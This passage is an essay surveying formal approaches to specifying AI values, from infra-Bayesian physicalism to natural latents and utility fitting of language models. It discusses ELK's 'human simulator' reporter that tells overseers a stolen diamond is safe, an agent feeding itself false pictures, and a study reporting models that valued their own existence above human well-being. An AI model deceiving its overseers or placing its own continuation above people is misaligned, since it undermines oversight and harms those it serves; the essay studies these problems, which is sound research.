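A preference depends on the program that defines a number, as well as on the number itself. The program "return 1000000" has the same output as `world()`, but an agent with that program as its preference would be indifferent between all its actions, because none of them affects the result. Someone might likewise find π more beautiful if its 10<sup>100</sup>th digit were a 7. Nesov's format can express this preference, but it would never affect what the person does.

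A UDT agent needs utilities for all the histories its programs might have, but Nesov's version needs a utility only for the actual world. While searching for moral arguments, the agent works out what its other options would lead to, so nobody has to specify the value of those outcomes separately.

Axioms can also describe worlds that no program computes, so the format doesn't depend on premise 4. A commenter gave the example of Newton's laws, which they regarded as uncomputable. An agent could still state the laws in set theory, derive the conservation of energy and use it to make decisions.

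The format is so general that it rules out very little. To define utility as the number of days on which Ana thrives, someone would first have to define Ana and thriving mathematically, which is the difficulty behind premise 5.

### Changing the weight of a string

*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, by Slepnev (who posts as cousin_it), describes an agent that raises the weight of chosen strings under the universal prior. The agent can do this because some programs simulate worlds that contain the agent, so their output depends on what the agent does.

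Suppose the string G describes a flourishing mind and, for simplicity, is only 1,000 bits long. The agent can build a physical copy of this pattern in the village square or in Ben's cellar.

| Program | Length | Output if the agent builds in the square | Output if the agent builds in the cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out G | 1,000 bits | G | G |
| Simulate the world and print the pattern in the square | 300 bits | G | another string |
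| Simulate the world and print the pattern in the cellar | 310 bits | another string | G |

Building in the square adds 2<sup>−300</sup> to the weight of G, and building in the cellar adds 2<sup>−310</sup>, about a thousandth as much, so the agent builds in the square. Both amounts are tiny, but the agent only has to compare them. Its choice determines what the programs output but doesn't change the programs or their lengths.

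The agent's goal can depend on all the programs jointly, rather than being an average of utilities over separate worlds. Slepnev's example is an agent that wants a balance between paperclips and staples, so it minimises |*P*(*A*) − *P*(*B*)|, where *P*(*A*) is the weight of a paperclip string and *P*(*B*) is the weight of a staple string. Whether another paperclip is good depends on how many paperclips and staples all the other programs contain.

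*Ambient control of the arithmetical hierarchy* (2011) applies the same reasoning to Chaitin's constant Ω, the probability that a random program halts. If a 300-bit program simulates the agent's world and halts only if the agent presses a button, pressing it makes Ω larger by 2<sup>−300</sup>. The post raises the concern that the agent also seems to control facts about oracles more powerful than a halting oracle. One commenter replied that decisions normally look this way to a program making them. Another added that an agent controls such facts only if it can predict how they depend on its actions, so most mathematical facts are outside its control.

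### Easy copies and good lives

The prior gives more weight to copies that are easier to find, so one copy in the square counts as much as about a trillion copies in places that take 40 more bits to specify. In the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Dai objects that there is no obvious reason to care more about things with simple locations, and that objection applies here too.

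The agent wouldn't necessarily favour simple minds, because if a mind already exists in the simulated world, printing its description takes few extra instructions, however complicated the mind is. But shorter descriptions take up less space, so if the designers mark several strings as good, the agent has a reason to choose a compact one and fit more copies into the places that are easy to locate.

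The agent could also add weight by describing a life without creating one. Carving G into a rock in the square adds as much weight as a living brain that a program could find and read equally easily, and it is much less work than raising a child. The designers could instead choose a string that records a whole life, moment by moment. To write that string, the agent might have to work out the life in such detail that someone in effect lives it. But it could then make a trillion more copies of the recording, which would add weight without adding any experience.

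### Which computations the universe runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) assigns value to the computations that the universe runs. The agent's hypotheses are joint beliefs about the physical universe and what programs output. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if its physical state depends on the result.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. The universe has run the computation if its history is consistent only with the answer 63, but not if its history could have been exactly the same with an answer of 16 or 42. In the second case, nobody has worked out the product on a calculator or in their head, or even arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

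The dependence can be partial. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. The two cases overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so a total of 0.4 of the lamp's behaviour doesn't depend on the program. Kosoy and Appel prove that the universe then runs the program with probability at least 0.6.

An agent certain that 7 × 9 is 63 can't meaningfully ask whether the universe would be different if the answer were 42. The theory therefore uses infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions and the agent judges each policy by its worst case in that set. Kosoy explained in the comments that with ordinary probabilities, more or less every program would count as running all the time.

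This definition handles the carved rock better than Slepnev's does. A carving that matches someone's life by luck doesn't count as running the computation, because it would look the same whatever the computation's result. If the agent works out the life and then records it, the universe has run the computation, and further copies of the recording add nothing.

### Values without a physical ontology

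Different hypotheses can describe the universe in terms of fields, particles or villagers. The agent uses a procedure called the bridge transform to translate each hypothesis into beliefs about which computations are running, then discards the physical description. Its values are a loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. The loss depends only on what the computations output and which of them the universe runs, so the function can stay the same when the agent changes its theory of physics.

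In the village from the first section, one program stores Ana's welfare directly as 4. The other stores a sum of 5 and a difference of 3, which together imply that her welfare is 4. Both states determine the result of a computation of her welfare, so both worlds count as running that computation. The utility function therefore doesn't have to refer to the variables either program uses.

Kosoy and Appel considered translating every physical theory into the terms of the agent's values instead. They objected that this makes absurd hypotheses too easy to state. For example, once a hypothesis contains a rule for recognising paperclips, it takes few extra instructions to add that a constant of nature doubles when all paperclips are red.

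To make an agent value diamond, its designers choose a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition. The agent then wants the universe to run that theory's calculations for histories that contain a lot of diamond. A definition based on chemistry and one based on quantum mechanics might agree in our universe but differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel see no single right choice between them. How to handle theories that involve chance is an open problem.

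For human values, an innate model of people, like the one in Kosoy's earlier proposal, would take the place of physics. Someone would still have to find and state that model, which is most of the difficulty in premise 5. But they would only have to do it once, not separately for every program that might be the world.

All of this assumes there is a fact about which computations a physical system runs. A common objection is that this depends on how one interprets the system, so the same object could be simulating a sleepy cat under one interpretation and terrible suffering under another. In an online discussion of this objection, Jessica Taylor proposed counting a computation only if the system would behave differently had the computation come out differently, which is close to Kosoy and Appel's approach. Percy (2024) examined computational theories of consciousness and found that each was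 hard to reconcile at once with the claims that computation has real effects, that it doesn't matter what a system is made of, and that nearly everything isn't conscious. Percy thinks some complex algorithms might still avoid the problem.

Kosoy and Appel raise a related doubt. If a hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, the theory treats that fact as part of the physical universe, so which computations count as running seems to depend on what the agent already knows. They offer the possible answer that the agent is part of the universe, so anything it has learned is recorded there.

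### The monotonicity principle

In the 2021 theory, running more computations can never make the world worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Kosoy's example is an agent that cares only about its own experiences and can have just two, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The agent must rank having both experiences at least as high as having either one, and it can't rank having neither above any other case. An agent that hated green rooms could not prefer seeing only the red room to seeing both.

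It follows that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and that creating another world can never be bad, even if everyone in it suffers. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome.

This is because the theory can establish that the universe runs a computation, but never that it doesn't, since a closer look might always reveal tiny features of the world that depend on that computation. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore assumes that any suffering it can't rule out is already happening somewhere.

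*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* describes an agent that can create a person and torture them for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. Let the torture be worth −100 and the ice cream 1, and suppose that running the same computation twice is no worse than running it once:

| | The same torture isn't happening elsewhere | The same torture is already happening elsewhere |
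|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −100 |
| Accept | −99 | −99 |

The worst case is −100 if the agent refuses and −99 if it accepts, so it accepts. It can't assume that the child is already eating the same ice cream somewhere else, because that would be better than the worst case.

The post argues that this would happen to any infra-Bayesian agent that values each additional identical copy less than the last. Kosoy replied that the agent must also consider it possible that anything is being simulated somewhere. The physicalist theory allows this because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent adopts a more detailed description of the world. Kosoy suspected that this matters for learning but did not know whether it was necessary.

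Another commenter thought the problem was the pessimism. Random damage makes a city worse but might improve a minefield, so the commenter suggested that an agent should expect unknown influences to push the world's value towards that of a thoroughly scrambled environment rather than the worst possible one.

### Responses and a revision

Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that people seem to have preferences that break the principle, and listed four possible responses, with the most plausible first:

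1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so.
2. Something is wrong with the theory.
3. Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so an agent that allows for an afterlife won't rank death as the very worst outcome. Preferring death to some other fate would then reflect a belief that death isn't really the end of everything.
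4. People should accept the principle and its odd consequences.

The third response changes what people mean, because someone who would rather not exist than suffer endlessly usually isn't hoping for an afterlife. The first amounts to accepting that the theory doesn't describe human values as they are. Kosoy and Appel also argued that an AI that followed the principle might do little harm, because it would usually have better uses for its resources than creating suffering. Even if they are right, the 2021 theory can't represent the wish that certain suffering never happen, which is among the strongest wishes people have.

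*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new version keeps only the cases in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis allows, so an agent can conclude that a computation isn't running. If nothing suggests that the torture is happening elsewhere, refusing is worth 0 and accepting is worth −99, so the agent refuses.

Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021, but expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. The revised theory does lose the desirable property that learning something only rules possibilities out. Suppose an agent knows neither the result of a calculation nor whether anything physical depends on it. Under the new bridge transform, nothing does, so the universe doesn't count as running the calculation. Under a more specific hypothesis that includes the result, the universe does count as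 running it, even though the transform had excluded that possibility. The post describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap.

Under the revised theory, an agent can also want to avoid running a computation in its own reasoning. For example, it could use rules of thumb instead of a detailed simulation to judge whether an experience would be terrible, because a sufficiently detailed simulation would be the experience.

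### A valley that nobody visits

Many people want wild places to exist even if nobody ever sees them. Suppose Ana wants an unvisited valley, with its forest and waterfall, to survive. The lack of visitors isn't a problem for either approach, because programs can read out the valley and the universe can run computations there without an observer.

Slepnev's proposal fails for a different reason. The agent would need a string that describes the valley, and a detailed survey on a hard disk could contain the same string. If the disk were easier to find than the valley, the agent would protect the disk and let the forest in the valley burn.

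Infra-Bayesian physicalism needs a theory that defines forests and waterfalls. If nature is part of people's innate model of the world, Ana already has a rough version of such a theory. But real water doesn't exactly follow any simple theory of waterfalls, and it isn't obvious how closely it must follow one before the universe counts as running that theory's calculations.

A computer could also run the calculations. If it simulated the valley in enough detail, the loss function would treat the simulation and the valley as the same thing, so losing one would make no difference as long as the other remained. Many people would accept this for a simulated person who thinks and feels, but far fewer would for a forest.

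If Ana values the valley partly because it developed without human planning, the computation she cares about has to include the millions of years that shaped it. This rules out a simulation that starts with the trees already in place, but not a simulation of the whole history. If she would still prefer the real valley to that simulation, her preference is about what the valley is made of, and the agent discards that information before it applies its loss function. A defender of the theory would answer that there is no further difference for her to care about, since a universe that is itself a program contains only computed forests.

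## Valuing the contents of a learned world model

Ana's wish for the valley is about a forest and a waterfall, not particles or computations. The forest and the waterfall are part of her world model, the internal description of her surroundings that she has built up from experience. Such a model consists mostly of latent variables, which a person infers and never observes directly. For example, Ana observes the light that reaches her eyes and infers the tree that reflected it. Some theorists therefore treat values as functions of the latent variables in an agent's own model.

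### Learning a model first

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) starts with an everyday example in which his dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. His judgement is about the dogs in his mental model. Because he cares how the real dogs are, he also has a reason to keep the model accurate.

A machine could work the same way in two steps. It first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the states of that model. In the first step it picks the single most probable program:

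$$q_0=\arg\max_q\;P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *h* is the agent's history of actions and observations, and *q* ranges over programs that can use random numbers. *P*(*h* | *q*) is the chance that *q* would return those observations in response to those actions. In the second step, the agent averages over the hidden states the program may have gone through:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

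Each *z* is a possible history of hidden states. If the model gives a 90% chance that the grain store holds six units and a 10% chance that it is empty, an agent that values grain by the unit assigns this history a utility of 5.4.

Alex Mennen's proposal, which also attached utility to hidden states, requires a utility for every program that fits the history, while Hibbard's requires one only for the program the agent has learned. But Hibbard's agent ignores every other program. In the sealed room, the program with people outside had four times the weight of the one without them. Hibbard's agent would act as if the people certainly existed, unless a single random program covered both possibilities.

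Restricting the models also makes the utility function easier to compute. Hibbard considers models with finitely many states and notes that practical methods exist for learning them, though they may not find the best model. If the procedure for locating valued things in the model always finishes, a program can compute the utility of any finite history.

### What the designers have to assume

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard proposes writing a specification that the agent later matches to something in the model. For example, the utility function could give 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and the specification could include a description of him, an address and some photographs.

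How well this works depends on what the designers know. For chess, they can program the whole model in advance. For the physical world, they know enough to describe people, businesses or crops, but not enough to write out a complete model. Hibbard thinks that if they know nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible and every other kind runs into serious difficulty too.

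The method therefore assumes that exactly one structure in the learned model fits the specification. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps looking. This assumption is premise 5 applied to one program at a time, in an environment the designers partly understand. Hibbard leaves the matching to research on recognising people and objects.

One can picture Hibbard's worked example as three lamps. At each step, the second lamp copies the first lamp's previous state, and the third copies the second's. The first lamp comes on if exactly one of the other two was on, but with 1% probability it does the opposite. The agent sees only the first and third lamps. Its specification is "the variable that I don't observe", and it gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses that variable correctly.

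The two visible lamps usually repeat a pattern of seven steps. Two lamps have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so the agent's model needs a third variable to explain the pattern. That variable fits the specification. Hibbard restates the example in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) and says the probability of learning the true rules is close to 1 after long enough training.

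The agent can also replace what it sees with pictures of its choice, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box, but Hibbard proves that it won't. If it watches the real lamps, it always knows the state of the second lamp, because that is the state it saw the first lamp in one step earlier. If it stops watching, it has to extrapolate, and each step may bring an exception it doesn't see. After a hundred steps, its guesses would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

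Hibbard concludes that agents with model-based utility functions avoid delusion because they need accurate estimates. This conclusion is too general, since the agent in the example gets its utility by guessing. An agent that wants John Smith to be healthy doesn't benefit from looking at him unless what it sees helps it act. It still has no use for false pictures, because its model predicts that they won't make him healthier.

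Hibbard finds it reasonable to assume that people also learn a model of the world and attach their motives to structures in it, such as the one representing their mother, and that these attachments may change as they learn more.

### The pointers problem

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth agrees that human values are functions of latent variables, and argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that this makes it hard to define what it means to satisfy them. People want the things they value to be real, and believing in them isn't enough. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts, for example, wants ghosts to actually be happy. But if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could make this wish come true or prevent it from coming true.

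To a person, a latent variable in their own world model seems to refer to a thing in the world, much as a pointer in a program refers to a place in memory. The pointers problem is to work out what a person's latent variables refer to, if anything, in the world or in someone else's model.

Wentworth models an ideal person whose world model is a network of causes and effects and whose utility function is defined on the network's variables. To choose well, this person needs to know only how their utility changes with the variables their actions affect, and never has to calculate the total. They can therefore value the happiness of people they will never meet or think about. Such values don't influence their choices, so an observer can't infer them from those choices, even by assuming that the person reasons perfectly. Mindermann and Armstrong also found goals impossible to infer from behaviour,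 but those goals did influence it.

An AI that tries to learn what people value could show them pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. People would rank a world lower if the pictures included news of a massacre, but they would miss massacres that the pictures left out. The AI might conclude that people want massacres to stay out of the news. If the AI asks people to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences using their own model of the world, which may not include the action, just as the model of someone living before modern science had no variable for genetic engineering.

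Wentworth sees a dilemma here. If the AI adopts the person's model, it inherits the model's mistakes and predicts badly. If it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

### Two models of a haunted mill

Suppose Ana believes that a ghost lives in the old mill and wants it to be happy. According to her model, the ghost is unhappy on half of all nights. On those nights the mill's lamp flickers with 80% probability, and the dog next door independently howls with 80% probability. On happy nights both probabilities are 20%.

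A robot's model of the same mill has no ghost in it. The lamp flickers on half of all nights because of draughts, and the light disturbs the dog, which howls on 68% of the nights when the lamp flickers and 32% of the others. The two models make identical predictions:

| | Flickering and howling | Flickering only | Howling only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's model | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% |
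| The robot's model | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% |

The robot wants to help Ana, but it has no variable for the ghost's mood. It could try to raise Ana's estimate of that mood. After a night with neither sign, her model gives a 94% chance that the ghost is happy, so with that aim the robot would mend the window and take the dog away. Ana doesn't want that, because in her model the ghost causes the flickering, and a steady lamp wouldn't cheer it up.

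Mending the window would also test the two models. Ana's model predicts that the dog will still howl on 50% of nights, and the robot's model predicts 32%. If the howling becomes rarer, Ana may stop believing in the ghost. Neither the result nor any comparison of the two models would determine what she should want instead, because that depends on her other values. For example, if she cared about the ghost because she cares about the dead miller, she might decide to look after his grave.

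Other latent variables have clearer referents. Wentworth gives the example of trees, which are a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps to predict others. An alien with a very different model could notice the same pattern, so the word "tree" at least has something to refer to.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

De Blanc looked for a map between two models by comparing their structure. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers whether ordinary machine learning could find such a map. In its example, an AI operates a building that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the building will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecasts and choose a sequence whose forecast looks good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow,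 and in one of them a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it.

To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the theft. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's latent variables to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

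Two different reporters would do equally well on these data. The "direct translator" finds the function of the predictor's variables that corresponds to the human concept. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the building. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever people are right, but when a fake picture fools people, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the training data contain any human mistakes, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

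The report proceeds as a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for a case where it fails. One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. This is meant to favour the translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the simulator, which has to contain a person's entire way of reasoning about the world. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the size of the simulator depends only on the human model. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, a definition of "diamond" or "person" in its terms could be longer than a description of how people reason.

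Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor is a probabilistic model and the only difficulty is finding how its variables correspond to human ones. At worst, nothing in the best predictor resembles a diamond. They compare this to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who simulate it. People might still recognise themselves in the code once they found the right way to interpret it, and it might then be obvious that the interpretation was correct. They wanted a procedure for confirming such an interpretation but did not have one. They could not say whether ontology identification was 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

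The project avoids the problem of the ghost because it is limited to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that answers to even the narrowest questions might be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a powerful AI. Such a function would allow the AI to act well on human values without translating every concept people have, but it would not represent those values.

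### What came of the project

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center then held a competition, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for 56 of them. Its *ELK prize results* describes the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since the simulator ignores most of that state. But a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary more without being more honest.

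The centre has since turned to a more basic problem, explaining why a neural network behaves as it does without relying on samples of its behaviour. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a possible application, detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, such as a fake picture of a diamond. Its author can't explain how this would work, and the centre has mostly put the idea aside for now. The author also says that the most neglected part of the programme is the question of what an AI should be aligned to.

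*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the centre's executive director, gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks every network's behaviour very likely has a good explanation, but sees less than a 50% chance that finding one is about as easy as training the network.

### When two models must share a variable

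Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which translation is certain to be possible. Take two observations, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and two agents whose models predict them equally well. A latent variable Λ in the first agent's model is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: Λ accounts for the whole connection between the observations. For someone who knows Λ, learning *X*<sub>1</sub> doesn't help to predict *X*<sub>2</sub>, so *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
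- Redundancy: each observation is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>.

The temperature of a settled gas in a container comes close. It can be calculated very precisely from measurements of the molecules in any one part of the container. Beyond the temperature, those measurements give almost no information about distant parts.

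Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is a natural latent, any latent variables the second agent uses will determine it, as long as they also account for the whole connection between the observations. Each observation is enough to work out Λ, so the observations share that information. The second agent's variables account for everything the observations share, so they must contain that information too.

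Conversely, if Λ accounts for the connection but isn't a natural latent, some other agent can predict equally well with variables that don't determine Λ. That agent can use *X*<sub>1</sub> as its variable, because anyone who knows *X*<sub>1</sub> learns nothing more about *X*<sub>1</sub> from *X*<sub>2</sub>. The robot at the mill uses the lamp this way. The ghost's mood meets the first condition but fails the second, since the lamp reveals it only 80% of the time, and the robot predicts equally well without it.

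Suppose Ana and the robot check the lamp and the dog a hundred times a night, and the checks are independent given the ghost's mood. Either record makes the mood practically certain, so any model that explains why the records agree must contain a variable from which the mood can be inferred. In the robot's model, that variable might be the strength of the wind. The theorem guarantees a translation from "the ghost is unhappy" to "the wind is strong", but Ana didn't want less wind. One variable can be worth caring about and another not, even when both carry the same information about everything anyone observes.

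### Approximate versions and the latest theorem

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the deviation in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results almost always agree unless the coin is nearly fair. Someone who knows every flip in one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the result of the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

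Another version of the redundancy condition is easier to test in data. It allows Λ to contain irrelevant noise and requires only that, once one observation is known, the other gives no further information about Λ. In a 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell argued that whenever such a noisy variable exists, so does one without the noise, with errors at most about nine times as large, but one step of their proof turned out to be wrong.

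In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, written with the help of AI models and checked by computer. It covers any two observations with finitely many possible values and shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, a limit others soon reduced to 96. With a factor of 96, if the noisy variable's errors add up to 0.01 bits, the proof guarantees only that the clean variable's errors add up to at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly all the information a yes-or-no variable can hold. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is nearer 2.

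### From the theorem to real minds

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the two observations. People and a much more capable AI would disagree about many things, but their predictions only have to match for those two observations. They might agree about where the chairs in a room are even if they disagree about next month's weather.

The redundancy condition is harder to meet for the things people value most. A missing friend's happiness may leave no trace that reaches anyone, let alone two separate traces that each settle whether the friend is happy. A smile may hide misery, so a face alone isn't always enough to work out how someone feels. The theorem shows that in such cases agreement about the observations can't guarantee that translation succeeds, though it still might.

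The theorem guarantees that a function translating one agent's variables into the other's exists, but this function may be hard to find, because the theorem doesn't limit how long it takes to write down or compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that in practice minds share many concepts. Small children learn a new word from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things it could refer to. Researchers have found apparent counterparts of human concepts inside neural networks, and 2024 work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggests that different networks largely arrive at common internal representations.

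This is good evidence about the concepts people use every day, but weaker evidence about minds in general, because human children have similar brains and most large networks learn from text and pictures that people made. It also concerns familiar situations, and two minds could agree about every ordinary person but disagree about whether an exact simulation of one is a person.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

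Researchers can directly test whether a language model's choices fit a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and required the answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, to cancel any bias toward the first option.

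They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ<sup>2</sup>(*x*), and the chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time. A function of this kind can't reproduce a cycle, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more often. It therefore fits badly if a model's choices go round in circles.

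The utilities fit large models' choices well. For GPT-4o, they predicted 92% of the choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy had a correlation of about 0.76 with a model's score on a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities.

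Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity as it processed the description. For the smallest model, the formula did little better than chance, but for a model with 70 billion parameters, it predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Some variable in the large network therefore carries information about value, though this doesn't establish that the network uses the variable when it chooses.

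Some of the values were disturbing. In some cases, models valued their own existence more than human well-being. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences are coherent by making small changes to a choice. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. For example, a model that would rather save ten villagers than a painting should also rather save eleven. Even the most capable models often failed these tests, and greater capability didn't make them more coherent. Models did better when they had time to reason before answering.

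The two findings are compatible. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so fitted utilities that were wrong about 8% of them would be wrong about roughly 10,000 pairs. Many of the pairs are also easy, because the outcomes have little in common and one is much better. Small variations test whether a model's choices depend on the feature that supposedly makes A desirable. The findings of Ajayi and colleagues therefore count more against the claim that a stable set of values explains the choices than against the weaker claim that a utility function summarises most of them.

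Observed choices also depend on what the chooser expects to happen next. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this in multi-round games by separating the utility of outcomes from the value of actions. A selfish player would give away two coins if it expected three back in the next round, and a generous player might give them away expecting nothing. The utility function a researcher infers from the gift therefore depends on what they assume the player expected. This is a milder form of the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong found in human behaviour.

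### What the fitted numbers measure

The outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment are sentences that leave almost everything about the world unspecified. In Jeffrey's terms they are propositions, so a model's answer depends on both its values and its assumptions about the rest of the world. Someone who reads "You receive $5,000" may picture a prize or a debt repaid. A fitted utility for the sentence averages over such possibilities and doesn't assign a value to any complete world.

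A finite list of outcomes also can't test most of the premises about programs. Any ranking of 500 outcomes without gaps or cycles has a utility function, and a program can store it as a table, so the experiment can't show whether values over infinite histories are computable, or whether every world that matters is. The models also didn't have to find a parrot in the execution history of an unfamiliar program, because the sentence already contained the word "parrot".

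The results are even less informative about people. A language model is first trained on the writing of millions of people, and its developers then train it further to give the kinds of answers they want. A consistent ranking could come from either stage, and it need not match the ranking of any person whose writing was in the training data.

The method would also miss the gaps in preferences that matter most for premise 1. It requires a model to answer "A" or "B", so it can't record a judgment that neither option is better. Mazeika and colleagues took more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences. Forcing Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects to choose would likewise have produced an answer for every pair of gambles, even when they had no preference.
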